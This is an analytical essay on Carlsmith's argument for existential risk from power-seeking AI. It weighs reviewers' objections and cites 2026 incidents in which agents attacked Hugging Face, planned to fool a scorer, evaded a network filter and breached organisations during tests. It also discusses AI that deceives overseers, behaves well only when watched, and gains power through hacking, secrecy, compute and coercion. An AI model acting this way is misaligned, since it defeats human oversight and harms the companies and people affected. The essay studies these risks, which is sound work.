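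Someone could defend the premise by counting only the work that remains once the first team has its capable system. The dangerous product then needs no further work and the safe one needs two more years, so the relative difference is arbitrarily large. But this makes the premise far too easy to satisfy, because two weeks of extra work would also count as "much harder", and even Garfinkel presumably expects training against violence to take that long.

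The wording leaves unclear when to start measuring, so a careful reader could assign a low or a high probability depending on the starting point, while expecting the same things to happen. A more sensible reading would compare the extra work with the time and money developers will spend on it. On that reading, Soares's argument does support the premise, and his 95% is largely a prediction about competition and haste. Anyone who adopts that reading risks counting the same haste twice if they also treat it as a reason for pessimism about deployment in premise 4.

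Carlsmith recognises that the premises don't cover every case of this kind. In his replies to Soares, he lists worlds where "alignment is easy but we mess up anyway" among the scenarios the premises might miss. He doesn't think such scenarios account for close to half of the total risk. That judgment seems reasonable for someone who expects plenty of time, but much less so for someone who shares Soares's timeline.

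Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how long the interval will be. Carlsmith expects people to spend years working with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem, with increasingly useful help from AI tools. He expects developers to try systems out in limited settings first and withdraw them when something goes wrong, and he thinks it is misleading to imagine deployment as a single step. An army, for example, wouldn't give its nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI it obtained. Soares thinks that moving a system into the real world changes its circumstances so much that earlier good behaviour may not last, and that preparing for this would take considerable time and some mastery of the system's internals.

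He is also sceptical of some of the simpler tools that Carlsmith hopes might help, such as giving systems only short-term objectives. Soares objects that anyone who could reliably give a dangerous system a single short-term goal would already have solved the hard part of alignment. This objection seems insufficiently argued to me. Carlsmith suggests that a short time horizon is a coarse property and may be easier to produce and check than a detailed set of values, and Soares doesn't explain why it should be nearly as hard.

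Carlsmith also gives some weight to the possibility that alignment is easy. Systems may do what people train them to do, and they may not kill if nobody trains them to.

### What the Hugging Face attack adds

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide evidence on both sides of the comparison, though not equally.

The agents rarely stopped even when they recognised that the attack was outside their task. That fits Carlsmith's claim that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it, and it counts against the hope that systems will behave well as long as nobody deliberately trains them to do harm. But we don't know how hard OpenAI had tried to prevent such behaviour in training, so we can't infer from the attack how much work prevention would take.

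The evidence about detecting bad behaviour is mixed. The agents planned to fool the scorer, a clear case of systems working against a test, but their written reasoning let outsiders reconstruct much of what had happened. However, the outsiders needed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. If developers increasingly need AI systems to check other AI systems, they will first need a way to tell whether the checkers are behaving badly themselves.

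The attack bears most directly on $m$. OpenAI had already found GPT-5.6 Sol attractive enough to deploy to the public, and the model would join an unauthorised attack in at least one situation. If that model is close enough to an APS system, people have already built something like the second team's product without meaning to. Nobody has measured $a$. To measure it, developers would have to build an equally capable system that reliably declined to join such attacks, and record how much longer it took.

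Garfinkel's and Soares's views lead to different predictions about whether retraining will work. The attack is the kind of intermediate misbehaviour that Garfinkel expects people to notice and train away. Suppose OpenAI trains its models against it, then gives them new tasks where unauthorised access would help and they see no sign of monitoring. If the models leave other companies' servers alone, Garfinkel's low estimate will look better. If they behave well only when they think someone is watching, the retraining will have hidden the problem without fixing it, as Soares predicted.

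## Whether people would build and deploy such systems

Even if dangerous APS systems are much easier to build than safe ones, they can't do much harm unless people build them and let them influence the world. Premise 2 is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Premise 4 also requires that people deploy some that seek power in unintended ways. This is more puzzling, since nobody wants a machine that will act against them.

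### Pressure towards systems that plan

Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 is whether valuable tasks need planning and strategic awareness. He sees three sources of pressure towards systems that have both.

The main reason to build such systems is that they would be useful. Planning helps most in complicated and unfamiliar situations where trial and error is slow or expensive. A company launching a product can't try ten thousand versions and keep the best one, so it has to predict how each option would turn out. Even a system that only answers questions might benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Strategic awareness is useful because customers will want help with business, politics and war, and good advice on these requires some knowledge of how people gain and lose power.

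Developers might also end up with systems that plan because the most efficient training method produces them. Many valuable tasks, such as designing a railway system, have very little training data. It may be more efficient to train one general agent that learns quickly, perhaps by having many agents compete in a simulated world, and then adapt it to each task. Developers also teach their models about the world with huge amounts of internet text, which makes it hard to keep the models ignorant of their own situation.

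Planning could also appear by accident. If planning helps predict text, training a large enough network to predict text might produce planning inside it, and the developers might not be able to tell. A system could also infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless.

In the review that Open Philanthropy published, Garfinkel gives premise 2 the same 80% as Carlsmith but relies mainly on the argument from available techniques. He thinks a system that learns from enough experience can do anything a planner can. For example, a version of AlphaGo that never looked ahead could in principle match the real one after enough games. Carlsmith replies that he finds it hard to see how a system that lands on a new planet could build a working car out of strange materials by a deadline without predicting the results of its actions.

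Garfinkel and Carlsmith mean different things by planning. Garfinkel means improving a system's behaviour by using simulated experience instead of real experience. Carlsmith means deciding what to do in a particular case, however the system learned to do it. The difference hardly affects premise 2, because Garfinkel agrees that without planning, systems would often need an impractical amount of real experience, and Carlsmith counts any reduction in that amount as an incentive.

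Garfinkel is more doubtful that planning will appear by accident. He doesn't see how it could arise in a simple feedforward network of any size, which passes information once from input to output. He suggests looking for models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. Developers have since deliberately built models that reason at length before they answer, so these models support the argument from usefulness more than the argument from accident.

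He also suspects that strategic awareness would be hard to leave out of a system that plans. It might be difficult, for example, to build an autonomous weapon that can predict the important effects of its actions but can't predict that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from turning it off.

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems either didn't plan or lacked strategic awareness, and he took this as a possible clue that the economy wouldn't need systems with both. That clue now points the other way, because many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 understood how credentials and infrastructure could help them.

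### Specialised and modular systems

The best case against premise 2 is that people could automate the same work with systems that don't plan. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance Carlsmith had seen, and perhaps most valuable tasks will turn out to be similar. Specialised tools are also often better at their jobs, as the best separate torches, cameras and speakers are better than the ones in an iPhone. But people still carry the phone, because one general system is easier to store and coordinate than several specialised ones. Similarly, a factory owner who redesigns a product would rather reuse general-purpose robots than buy new ones.

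A company could also divide a large task among many simple systems, as in Carlsmith's example of four programs that together do a chief executive's planning. People could do some of the steps themselves, which would give them a way to check the rest. But as the machines get faster, the human steps will slow the whole task down, and competing companies will be tempted to remove them. Human approval also provides little check if the person doesn't understand the plans.

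Modular design would make premise 2 false only if the combined system didn't plan with strategic awareness, or if people had little reason to build combinations that did.

Garfinkel thinks the distinction between unified and modular systems might still be very important. People mostly do engineering in groups. For example, thousands of people with different skills, using many pieces of software, have worked on the International Space Station. If AI takes over such work, he would bet on a good deal of modularity. It may then be more helpful to compare AI systems to institutions than to evolved animals. Dangerous behaviour might come from how people connect the models rather than from how they train each one, and keeping humans involved would be a more promising precaution.

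In his replies, Carlsmith agrees that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very large human would often lead to mistakes. He also agrees that there is more reason for optimism if power-seeking appears only when many systems interact. But he warns that developers could end up with an organisation and components that are both hard to understand. If they need machine learning even for basic cognitive tasks, much of the important thinking will happen inside the components.

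So a reader who expects modular systems can still give premise 2 a high probability, but should then judge premise 3 with modular systems in mind. A reader who accepts premise 2 because an automated company would count as a planner should not base their probability for premise 3 entirely on the difficulty of training a single neural network.

The danger of APS systems and the possibility that they deserve moral consideration might also discourage people from building them. Carlsmith mentions both reasons but doesn't expect all developers to give them the same weight.

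### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

A technology that is hard to make safe won't necessarily be used unsafely. Carlsmith says that if engineers had never learned to stop planes from crashing, people would avoid flying, and we wouldn't see constant crashes. Similarly, if nobody can give cleaning robots the right objectives, few robots will be killing people's cats, because companies will have trouble selling them.

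Failures are also expensive for the company responsible. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The victims of a large enough AI failure might include the people who decided to deploy the system.

Carlsmith explains why someone might deploy a misaligned system by separating what the decision-makers believe from what they stand to gain or lose. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, whether the system is deceiving them, and how well they can predict the conditions it will meet. If the system is aligned, deploying it may bring them profit, prestige, military power or a cure for a disease. Deployment may also let them keep up with a competitor or stop someone else from deploying first.

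Developers may gain from deploying an AI system even if it is misaligned. The system could make money for years before it seeks power, or developers may think that any trouble will be rare or easy to contain. They have to weigh the possible gains against lawsuits, regulation, damage to their reputation, and harm to themselves and everyone else.

Carlsmith presents this as a diagram, but it is easy to put some numbers on it. Let $q$ be the decision-makers' probability that the system is misaligned. They expect to gain $G$ if it is aligned and $g$ if it isn't, and $L$ is the harm from misalignment that they count as a cost. $A$ is the value of their best alternative, such as testing for another year. They deploy if

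$$(1-q)G + q(g-L) > A.$$

Suppose that, for a company, $G = 10$, $g = 2$, $L = 50$ and $A = 5$, in billions of dollars. It will deploy if it thinks the chance of misalignment is below about 8.6%. If it counted the harm to everyone, and so set $L$ at 1,000, it would deploy only if it thought the chance was below about 0.5%. Carlsmith compares this gap to climate change, where the people who emit carbon suffer little of the resulting harm.

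The inequality also shows how a company could knowingly deploy a misaligned system. A company that is certain its system is misaligned has $q = 1$, and will still deploy if $g - L > A$. That could happen if the system is profitable in the short term, the company expects to contain the damage cheaply, and it would gain nothing by waiting. Garfinkel is more optimistic than Carlsmith about most of the argument, but he says that Carlsmith's reasons why people might knowingly use misaligned systems changed his views more than any other part of the report.

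### Competition and the number of developers

Competition can change the decision even if nobody's view of the risk changes. Suppose a rival is about to take the market, so another year of testing is worth −3 to the company instead of 5. The company would then accept a chance of misalignment of up to about 22%. If the company cuts its testing short, the rival has more reason to do the same, and each may push the other to accept more risk.

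Carlsmith doesn't think competition has to make AI developers abandon safety. Drug companies also gain by being first, but they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market prevent it. Whether the same mechanisms will work for AI depends on the laws and markets of the time, which we can't learn from an abstract model of a race.

The number of developers matters too. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is

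$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

With fifty developers it is about 92%. Real developers' mistakes won't be independent. If alignment is easy, it will probably be easy for most of them, and having many developers won't make much difference. But if safety depends on caution, the result may depend on the least cautious developer. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Similarly, the first developer to deploy may be the one who has most overestimated the system's safety.

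Developers who spend less on alignment may have more to spend on capability, so the least responsible people could end up with the most powerful systems. But responsible developers may attract more money and talent.

Lifland thinks readers tend to underestimate how much the number of developers matters. Carlsmith's premises lead them to ask whether a particular system will cause a disaster, when safety requires that no developer deploy a system that does. An anonymous software engineer who reviewed the report objected to the comparison with climate change, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. This is a good objection for the first few years, but Carlsmith expects the number of developers who can build these systems to grow unless someone acts to prevent it, so the comparison may become more accurate over time.

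### Systems that do well in testing

Even reckless developers will probably test a product before they release it, and they won't want one that ignores instructions. So Carlsmith is less worried about systems that obviously misbehave than about those that prove extremely useful in testing.

He imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps can design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning military strategies. They don't care about helping people, though, and would seize power if it got them more food and entertainment.

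At first, the scientists might contain the chimps well. Then a pandemic begins, and the chimps could design a vaccine quickly. Their advice could help a candidate win a Senate seat or a company make a billion dollars. Those who refuse to use the chimps lose elections or fall behind their competitors. As more people rely on the chimps, the chimps get more opportunities to take power, some of which may be worth taking.

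The example doesn't require the chimps to deceive anyone. They may cooperate sincerely in the laboratory because that is the best way to get food there, in which case the tests would accurately measure their behaviour in the laboratory but poorly predict it outside. The example does assume that people either don't recognise the danger or find the benefits too tempting, and that nobody can get the same vaccine from something safer, such as a specialised system that doesn't plan. Premise 2 therefore matters here too, because the more that only APS systems can do, the harder it is to refuse to use them.

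Deception would make the decision harder by making $q$ look smaller than it is. Carlsmith expects weak systems to lie badly, as children do, which would give developers some warning. But developers who can detect those lies may not detect the lies of a much cleverer system. A system might also appeal to people's moral concern for it to gain more freedom, whether or not it deserved that concern.

Ideally, a developer would consider both how a system behaved before release and how it could change afterward. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model assesses the overall risk of losing control but doesn't mention that misalignment could spread during deployment. Anthropic's risk report on its Mythos model discusses this, and Redwood Research considers the analysis largely good, but the report's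 later sections on overall risk don't refer to it. Developers who leave such changes out of their assessments will tend to underestimate $q$, even if they are careful and nobody is deceiving them.

### Objections to the account of deployment

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report, thought its discussion of deployment focused too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and too little on bias. Carlsmith calls his account a toy model and doesn't claim that people will calculate expected values. He also lists some less calculating motives, such as the thrill of discovery. But these points don't fully answer Nanda's objection, because a team that has spent years on a system may want so badly for it to be safe that it explains away a bad test result. The 8.6% threshold would then provide little protection, because the team would always find that $q$ was below it.

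Bias could also make people too cautious, as Carlsmith thinks it has with nuclear power. So the objection makes the probability of deployment less certain without clearly raising it. It does suggest looking at who decides whether to deploy, since outside evaluators with no stake in the product would be less likely to excuse its faults.

Lifland's objection about systems that aren't even superficially attractive also applies here. A government losing a war, for example, might use a system that had failed its tests. Someone who expects desperate or careless governments should add more than the percentage point or two that Carlsmith allows for cases outside his premises.

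The anonymous engineer also suggested that making AI systems more capable may require better control over their decisions. If so, market pressure would make systems somewhat safer, because a system that couldn't be trusted to follow instructions would also be a bad product. This is probably true of faults that customers notice, but it doesn't help with systems like the chimps, which follow instructions very well until they have a better option.

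### Deployment that nobody chose

Deployment can also happen without anyone deciding to release the system, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. He uses "deployment" to mean the point when a system moves from development or testing into a position of real-world influence. He treats this as a single moment for simplicity, though in practice a developer may give a system more influence gradually.

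On this definition, an AI that escapes from a laboratory and takes over computers elsewhere counts as "deployed" even if nobody released it as a product, and the damage it does can count towards the $1 trillion in premise 4. But premise 4 is conditional on premise 3, which compares safe systems with dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy. If premise 3 is false and an unattractive system escapes, the argument doesn't cover the harm. Carlsmith gives this as one example of how a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

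The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because it happened during an evaluation and mostly involved an unreleased model. Calling it unintentional deployment fits Carlsmith's definition better than excluding it, since the agents broke into another company's servers, which is real-world influence. If deployment meant only a product launch, premise 4 wouldn't cover the attack, and a laboratory could cause a trillion dollars of damage with a model it was still testing while premise 4 remained false.

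Unintentional deployment also complicates the inequality, which treats further testing as safe and gives it a value of $A$ whether or not the system is misaligned. If a system can do serious harm during a test, the developers have to subtract that risk from $A$. They may also have to decide whether to run the system at all, long before anyone considers releasing it.

### What AI companies did in 2026

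In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence for Carlsmith's account of competition, since the company made its willingness to pause depend on how close its rivals were.

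OpenAI and Anthropic became more cautious after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) says in *Path to Astra* that it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic (2026) says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

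In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connected the pause to incidents over the summer. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that had evaded a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, not just the release of a product, which makes sense if a model can do harm before anyone deploys it.

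OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the clearest evidence against the deployment half of premise 4, because a company with strong competitors found a problem in testing and gave up, or at least postponed, a valuable release. However, Carlsmith would expect this when a fault is visible, and he worries more about systems with hidden faults. GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to that case, since OpenAI had released it to the public before copies of it joined the attack.

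The pauses are weaker evidence. They show that companies will make some sacrifices for safety, but they followed incidents instead of preventing them, and a two-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a market. The pauses don't count against premise 2 either. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had better safeguards, so it evidently still wanted to build more capable agents.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress, and support global cooperation. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had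 promised to do the same. Evaluators who don't profit from a release could reduce the kind of bias that worries Nanda.

Coordinating on pace is harder because rivals have to agree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model on its own (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Delays like this make deployment less likely as long as each company can sustain them. If one company keeps going, the others will again have to decide how far behind they are willing to fall.

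## From harmful failures to permanent disempowerment

A deployed AI system that seeks power might only rob a bank, or it might help end human control of the world. The last three premises are that power-seeking causes trillion-dollar damage, that it leads to permanent human disempowerment, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives them probabilities of 65%, 40% and 95%. The 40% means he thinks people would have a better-than-even chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment even after trillion-dollar failures.

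### What the trillion-dollar threshold is for

Carlsmith distinguishes small failures from high-impact ones, and offers $1 trillion in damage only as an example of where to draw the line. The line separates two stages at which people could correct the problem. Premise 4 would be false if people learned enough from small incidents to prevent large ones, and premise 5 would be false if large ones occurred but people stopped them from spreading.

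The Chernobyl nuclear accident, which he lists at about $770 billion, fell short of the threshold. Covid-19 cost the United States about sixteen times the threshold, but people still ran the country's government, army and companies afterwards. Damage can therefore far exceed the threshold in premise 4 without the loss of human control that premise 5 describes.

People could also lose control without much damage. Carlsmith points out that an AI system might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. If many systems did this, humans could lose control of the economy while it was still growing. Premise 4, read strictly, would then be false even though humans had been disempowered. It makes more sense to count such a case as a high-impact failure, and Carlsmith's wording allows this because the dollar figure is only an example.

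### How AI systems could gain power

Carlsmith uses "correction" for what happens when people notice unintended power-seeking and prevent the system from getting or keeping what it was after. Correction is easy if a laboratory catches an AI opening a Bitcoin wallet. It is much harder if the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. He goes through a list of ways in which a system might gain power, partly to show how many obstacles it would meet:

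| Means | How it could help an AI system | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Better abilities | They make every other means more effective | Improvement may need computing power, new data and slow real-world trials |
| Secrecy | People can't stop what they haven't noticed | Banks, companies and governments monitor activity, and factories are hard to hide |
| Hacking | It gives access to money, information and automated equipment | Defences improve too, partly with the help of AI |
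| Computing power | The system can run more copies of itself, or faster ones | Others want the same computers, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars |
| Automated infrastructure | The system can act in the physical world without human workers | People may not have automated enough of it |
| Human labour | The system can pay, persuade or threaten people to do the rest | It needs money, persuasive skill or a credible threat |
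| New technology | Better weapons and hardware bring further power | Research can require laboratories, staff and physical experiments |

Copies of one system might also coordinate better than any group of humans. In the worst case, AI systems could threaten or kill people with biological weapons or armed drones. They wouldn't have to hate anyone to do this, since people trying to shut them down would be in their way. AI systems would have some unusual advantages in a war, because diseases can't infect them and an enemy might not know where to aim a retaliatory strike. But people would have advantages too, including infrastructure built for human use.

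All this makes getting power much harder than seeking it. An AI that beats the best human hacker may still lose to an agency full of hackers with the best available tools, including AI systems that follow instructions. It may also have to compete with other misaligned systems with different goals. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system better than humans at something can do anything physically possible.

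### The speed of progress

Writers on AI risk use "take-off" for the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than today's to AI that is far more capable and dangerous. A take-off could be fast, break sharply with earlier trends, leave one group far ahead of everyone else, or result from AI systems that speed up AI research. People often conflate these possibilities, but progress could be very fast and still leave several developers level with each other.

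Although the argument doesn't depend on a fast take-off, Carlsmith thinks that speed would make correction harder. People would have less time to learn from failures and more upheaval to deal with while they tried. A short lead would also be worth more. If capability on some measure doubles every $d$ months, a developer or an escaped AI system that is $t$ months ahead has an advantage of

$$2^{t/d}.$$

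A six-month lead is an advantage of about 19% if capability doubles every two years, but a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. In the fast case, the people trying to catch up may be using tools that no longer work against the more capable system.

Some corrective decisions can keep pace with this. Garfinkel pointed out to Carlsmith that a company can recall a product quickly. Laws, treaties and alignment research usually take much longer.

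### Whether warning shots would be enough

Carlsmith expects quite a few warning shots before any failure that causes a trillion dollars of damage. Weak systems are easier to stop and worse at judging which misbehaviour will succeed. Researchers may well provoke misbehaviour deliberately, in sealed environments they are confident they can control. Early warnings are the most useful because the failures are still small and there is more time to understand them.

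Garfinkel has argued that gradual progress should make catastrophe unlikely, because people would notice the problem well before it got out of control and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that fail in horrible and confusing ways.

Carlsmith finds this too optimistic. Developers may notice a problem without solving it, and a hurried fix may treat only the symptom. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn from the penalties which lies they detect, and avoid only those. There may also be fewer warning shots, or hardly any, as systems learn to avoid attempts to gain power that would fail. A system needs to understand the world fairly well to see how power could help it, and much the same understanding would let it see what happens to systems that get caught.

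Even a clear warning may not stop everyone. Carlsmith can imagine all the reasonably careful developers knowing that the leading systems would seek power in circumstances that could easily arise, and people using them anyway. He compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions kept making the problem worse. He admits the comparison is imperfect because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which would make it easier to act on.

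People have sometimes reacted to accidents more strongly than a simple calculation of their interests would suggest, as they did with nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted many more nuclear weapons in many more countries than there were in 2021. A bad enough AI failure might similarly lead to recalls, new safety standards, international agreements, or bans that nobody would consider today.

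He sees two main ways this kind of response could fail even if progress is gradual. First, the only reliable way to align a system might make it slower or less capable, a penalty that researchers call an alignment tax. Careful developers would then fall behind careless ones, and people using aligned systems to defend themselves against misaligned ones would fall behind too. Second, failures may stay hidden after deployment. A system with long-term goals could behave well for years because an open attempt at power would be too risky, then change its behaviour once other systems had caused enough disruption. One AI failure could therefore set off others that nobody had seen any sign of.

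Nanda thought the argument would be clearer if warning shots had a step of their own. Let $w$ be the probability that people get good warnings, $f_1$ the probability of trillion-dollar failures if they do, and $f_0$ the probability if they don't. Then, given the first three premises,

$$P(4) = w f_1 + (1-w) f_0.$$

One reader might think that warnings are likely but not very useful, with $w = 75\%$, $f_1 = 60\%$ and $f_0 = 80\%$. Another might think that warnings are as likely as not but would be extremely useful, with $w = 50\%$, $f_1 = 35\%$ and $f_0 = 95\%$. Both get Carlsmith's figure of 65%. After a series of alarming but harmless incidents, the first reader should hardly change her mind, while the second should become much more hopeful. Nanda's suggestion is a good one because a single number for premise 4 doesn't show this difference.

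### Whether rivals would keep AI systems in check

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives premise 5 a probability of 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. In his review published by Open Philanthropy, which gives his views as of July 2021, he accepts that AI systems could do damage on the scale of climate change. He says a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI. But he expects people to stop AI systems from going on to take over.

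His reason is that the world is already full of powerful agents with bad aims, and they hold each other in check. He describes China as a badly misaligned agent that probably seeks power, has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and controls the second-largest military in the world. He is quite worried about China, but other countries have contained it so far. Amazon is also very powerful and doesn't have humanity's interests at heart, but laws and markets direct most of what it does towards useful ends. He sees no reason to think a misaligned AI would be different, unless somebody suddenly built one in a world with no other advanced AI to counter it.

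Carlsmith answers that competition can keep any one agent from winning without helping those too weak to compete. No single human rules the world, and human institutions constantly obstruct each other, but this gives chimpanzees no power. He imagines many powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise the clicks on a different website. They might be evenly matched and hold each other in check indefinitely, while humans no longer had any influence over the outcome.

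China and Amazon consist of people, and their rivals can keep up in large part because they consist of people with roughly the same abilities. The comparison therefore shows that balances of power are common among humans, but the dispute is about whether humans would still be part of a balance that included AI systems.

Carlsmith thinks there are two ways humans could compete with misaligned AI systems. They could have aligned AI systems that are just as capable, or they could make up for lacking them with other advantages, such as good computer security, control over hardware, existing armies, and AI tools that don't plan. He calls the second "a temporary fix if it works at all", because the misaligned systems would keep improving. He suspects that he and Aschenbrenner mainly disagree about how long these other advantages would last.

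Aschenbrenner suggests several defences, such as using specialised AI systems to protect computer networks. People could also tell one AI to fight another, for instance by countering its hacking or disinformation, and he doesn't expect this to be hard even if alignment in general is. Carlsmith is less sure, because a system that would itself seize power in some circumstances is a risky defender, and whoever uses it will want to give it more resources and freedom so that it wins.

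Aschenbrenner's most concrete proposal is to control computing power. Advanced AI needs large numbers of chips in large buildings, so if a system began wreaking havoc, the US Navy could intercept shipments of hardware and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith agrees that this would help. But running a system takes much less computing power than training it, so a dangerous system might not need a large share of the world's computers. It could hide, buy or steal what it needed, or work for a company or government that would oppose such strikes. The people able to intervene might also not be certain enough to do so.

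Aschenbrenner's last main point is that many AI systems would have to fail in the same way at the same time. He finds it implausible that American and Chinese military systems, built to fight each other, would instead conspire against both countries. Carlsmith replies that misalignment could be widespread without any conspiracy. If nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones. He does find it comforting that AI systems with different aims would probably bargain and compete with people and one another rather than form a single bloc.

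The attack on Hugging Face bears on parts of this exchange. The agents cooperated without years of planning, but most were copies of one model, which is very different from an alliance between rival armies. The agents were also OpenAI's own, and it could contain them once it knew what they were doing. But control of the hardware is a strong defence only if somebody knows which hardware to switch off. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and OpenAI's discovery of its agents' probable role to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

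Another reviewer, the philosopher Ben Levinstein, wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI. This is a fair criticism, since none of the six premises addresses it. Suppose it is much harder to build an aligned system than a misaligned one, as premise 3 requires, but ten careful companies succeed anyway and one careless company doesn't. Premises 3 and 4 could both be true, and the aligned systems might still contain the damage. If ten companies failed and only one succeeded, both premises could still be true, but the outcome would be much worse. Levinstein also thought that humans might have advantages that don't depend on intelligence. Even so, he gave premise 5 a probability of 50%, which is higher than Carlsmith's.

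### Where correction would happen

Soares doubts that the world will ever see many failures that are both very large and correctable. He thinks there is only a narrow band of ability between systems too weak to do much damage and systems strong enough that they may do irreversible damage. If systems pass through that band in a few months, people won't have long to learn from the experience, and Soares doesn't expect them to respond well even if they get the chance. He assigns a probability of 95% to the last premise of the three-premise version, that deployed misaligned systems will cause an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith assigns it 20%.

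Carlsmith accepts part of this. Aschenbrenner suggested that a frightening failure might lead to a worldwide moratorium on such systems, during which people would use safer AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith answered that this would require a system frightening enough to make governments halt a very profitable industry but too weak to defeat them, and that few systems might be both.

However, the idea of a narrow band fits premise 4 less well than it fits a single dramatic attack, because the premise's trillion-dollar threshold is a total. A thousand thefts of a billion dollars each would reach it, and no system involved would need to be close to capable of overpowering humanity. Damage that built up this way over ten years would also give people ten years of warnings. Soares is probably right that the band is narrow if one system does all the damage in a week.

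Kokotajlo gives premise 5 a probability of 95%. He is pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond, and he thinks many people's optimism depends on warning shots that may never come in a useful form. His high number also makes more sense given that the premise assumes AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, people either got no useful warning or failed to act on it, and either would be a bad sign for how they would handle what came next. Carlsmith says things would look dire at that point, though he thinks the world might still start responding competently.

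The anonymous software engineer who objected to the comparison with climate change gives premise 4 only 10%, because he or she trusts warning shots and feedback loops to prevent failures from growing so large. But the engineer then gives premise 5 a probability of 90%. Multiplying the two premises shows how each forecaster rates the chance of going all the way from dangerous systems to disempowerment:

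| Forecaster | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both, given premises 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 25% | 5% | 1.3% |

Multiplying their probabilities for the premises gives Aschenbrenner and the engineer similar results, though they seem to disagree completely if one looks at a single premise. Both expect people to regain control in most cases, Aschenbrenner after serious damage and the engineer before it. This difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding when to act, since on the engineer's view waiting for a trillion-dollar disaster would be far too late.

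### The superforecasters' low numbers

The superforecasters were at least as worried as Carlsmith about the first three premises, but disagreed with him about what would happen afterwards. Their final figures imply about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070, and they thought only one in twenty such cases would end in disempowerment.

The individual views behind these figures varied widely. The superforecasters' first estimates for premise 4, which they made alone in September 2022, ranged from 0.001% to 100%. The person who gave 0.001% was certain that premises 2 and 3 would be true if APS systems became feasible, and so must have thought that people would refuse to deploy the dangerous systems or would contain them at once. The person who gave 100% put the chance that the damage would lead to disempowerment at 20%.

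The superforecasters' first median estimate for premise 5 was 13.5%. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where some others joined them, and by May 2023 the median had fallen to 5%. Carlsmith read their written arguments and says they didn't change his mind much, although he treats the numbers as some evidence that he is too worried.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate project from April and May 2023, in which eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people more concerned about AI tried to find the sources of their disagreement. Theoretical arguments mostly failed to persuade the sceptics, who would have given more weight to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. If the people who judged Carlsmith's premises thought similarly, their 25% and 5% may partly reflect how little AI systems had done by 2023.

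On that reading, they should now revise the two numbers by different amounts. AI agents have since broken into real companies without permission, which makes harmful failures more plausible. But those agents didn't defeat anyone who was seriously trying to stop them, so there is much less reason to raise the 5% than the 25%.

### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 were warning shots in Carlsmith's sense, so they are an early test of how people respond. There were victims besides Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations because tests were badly configured. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

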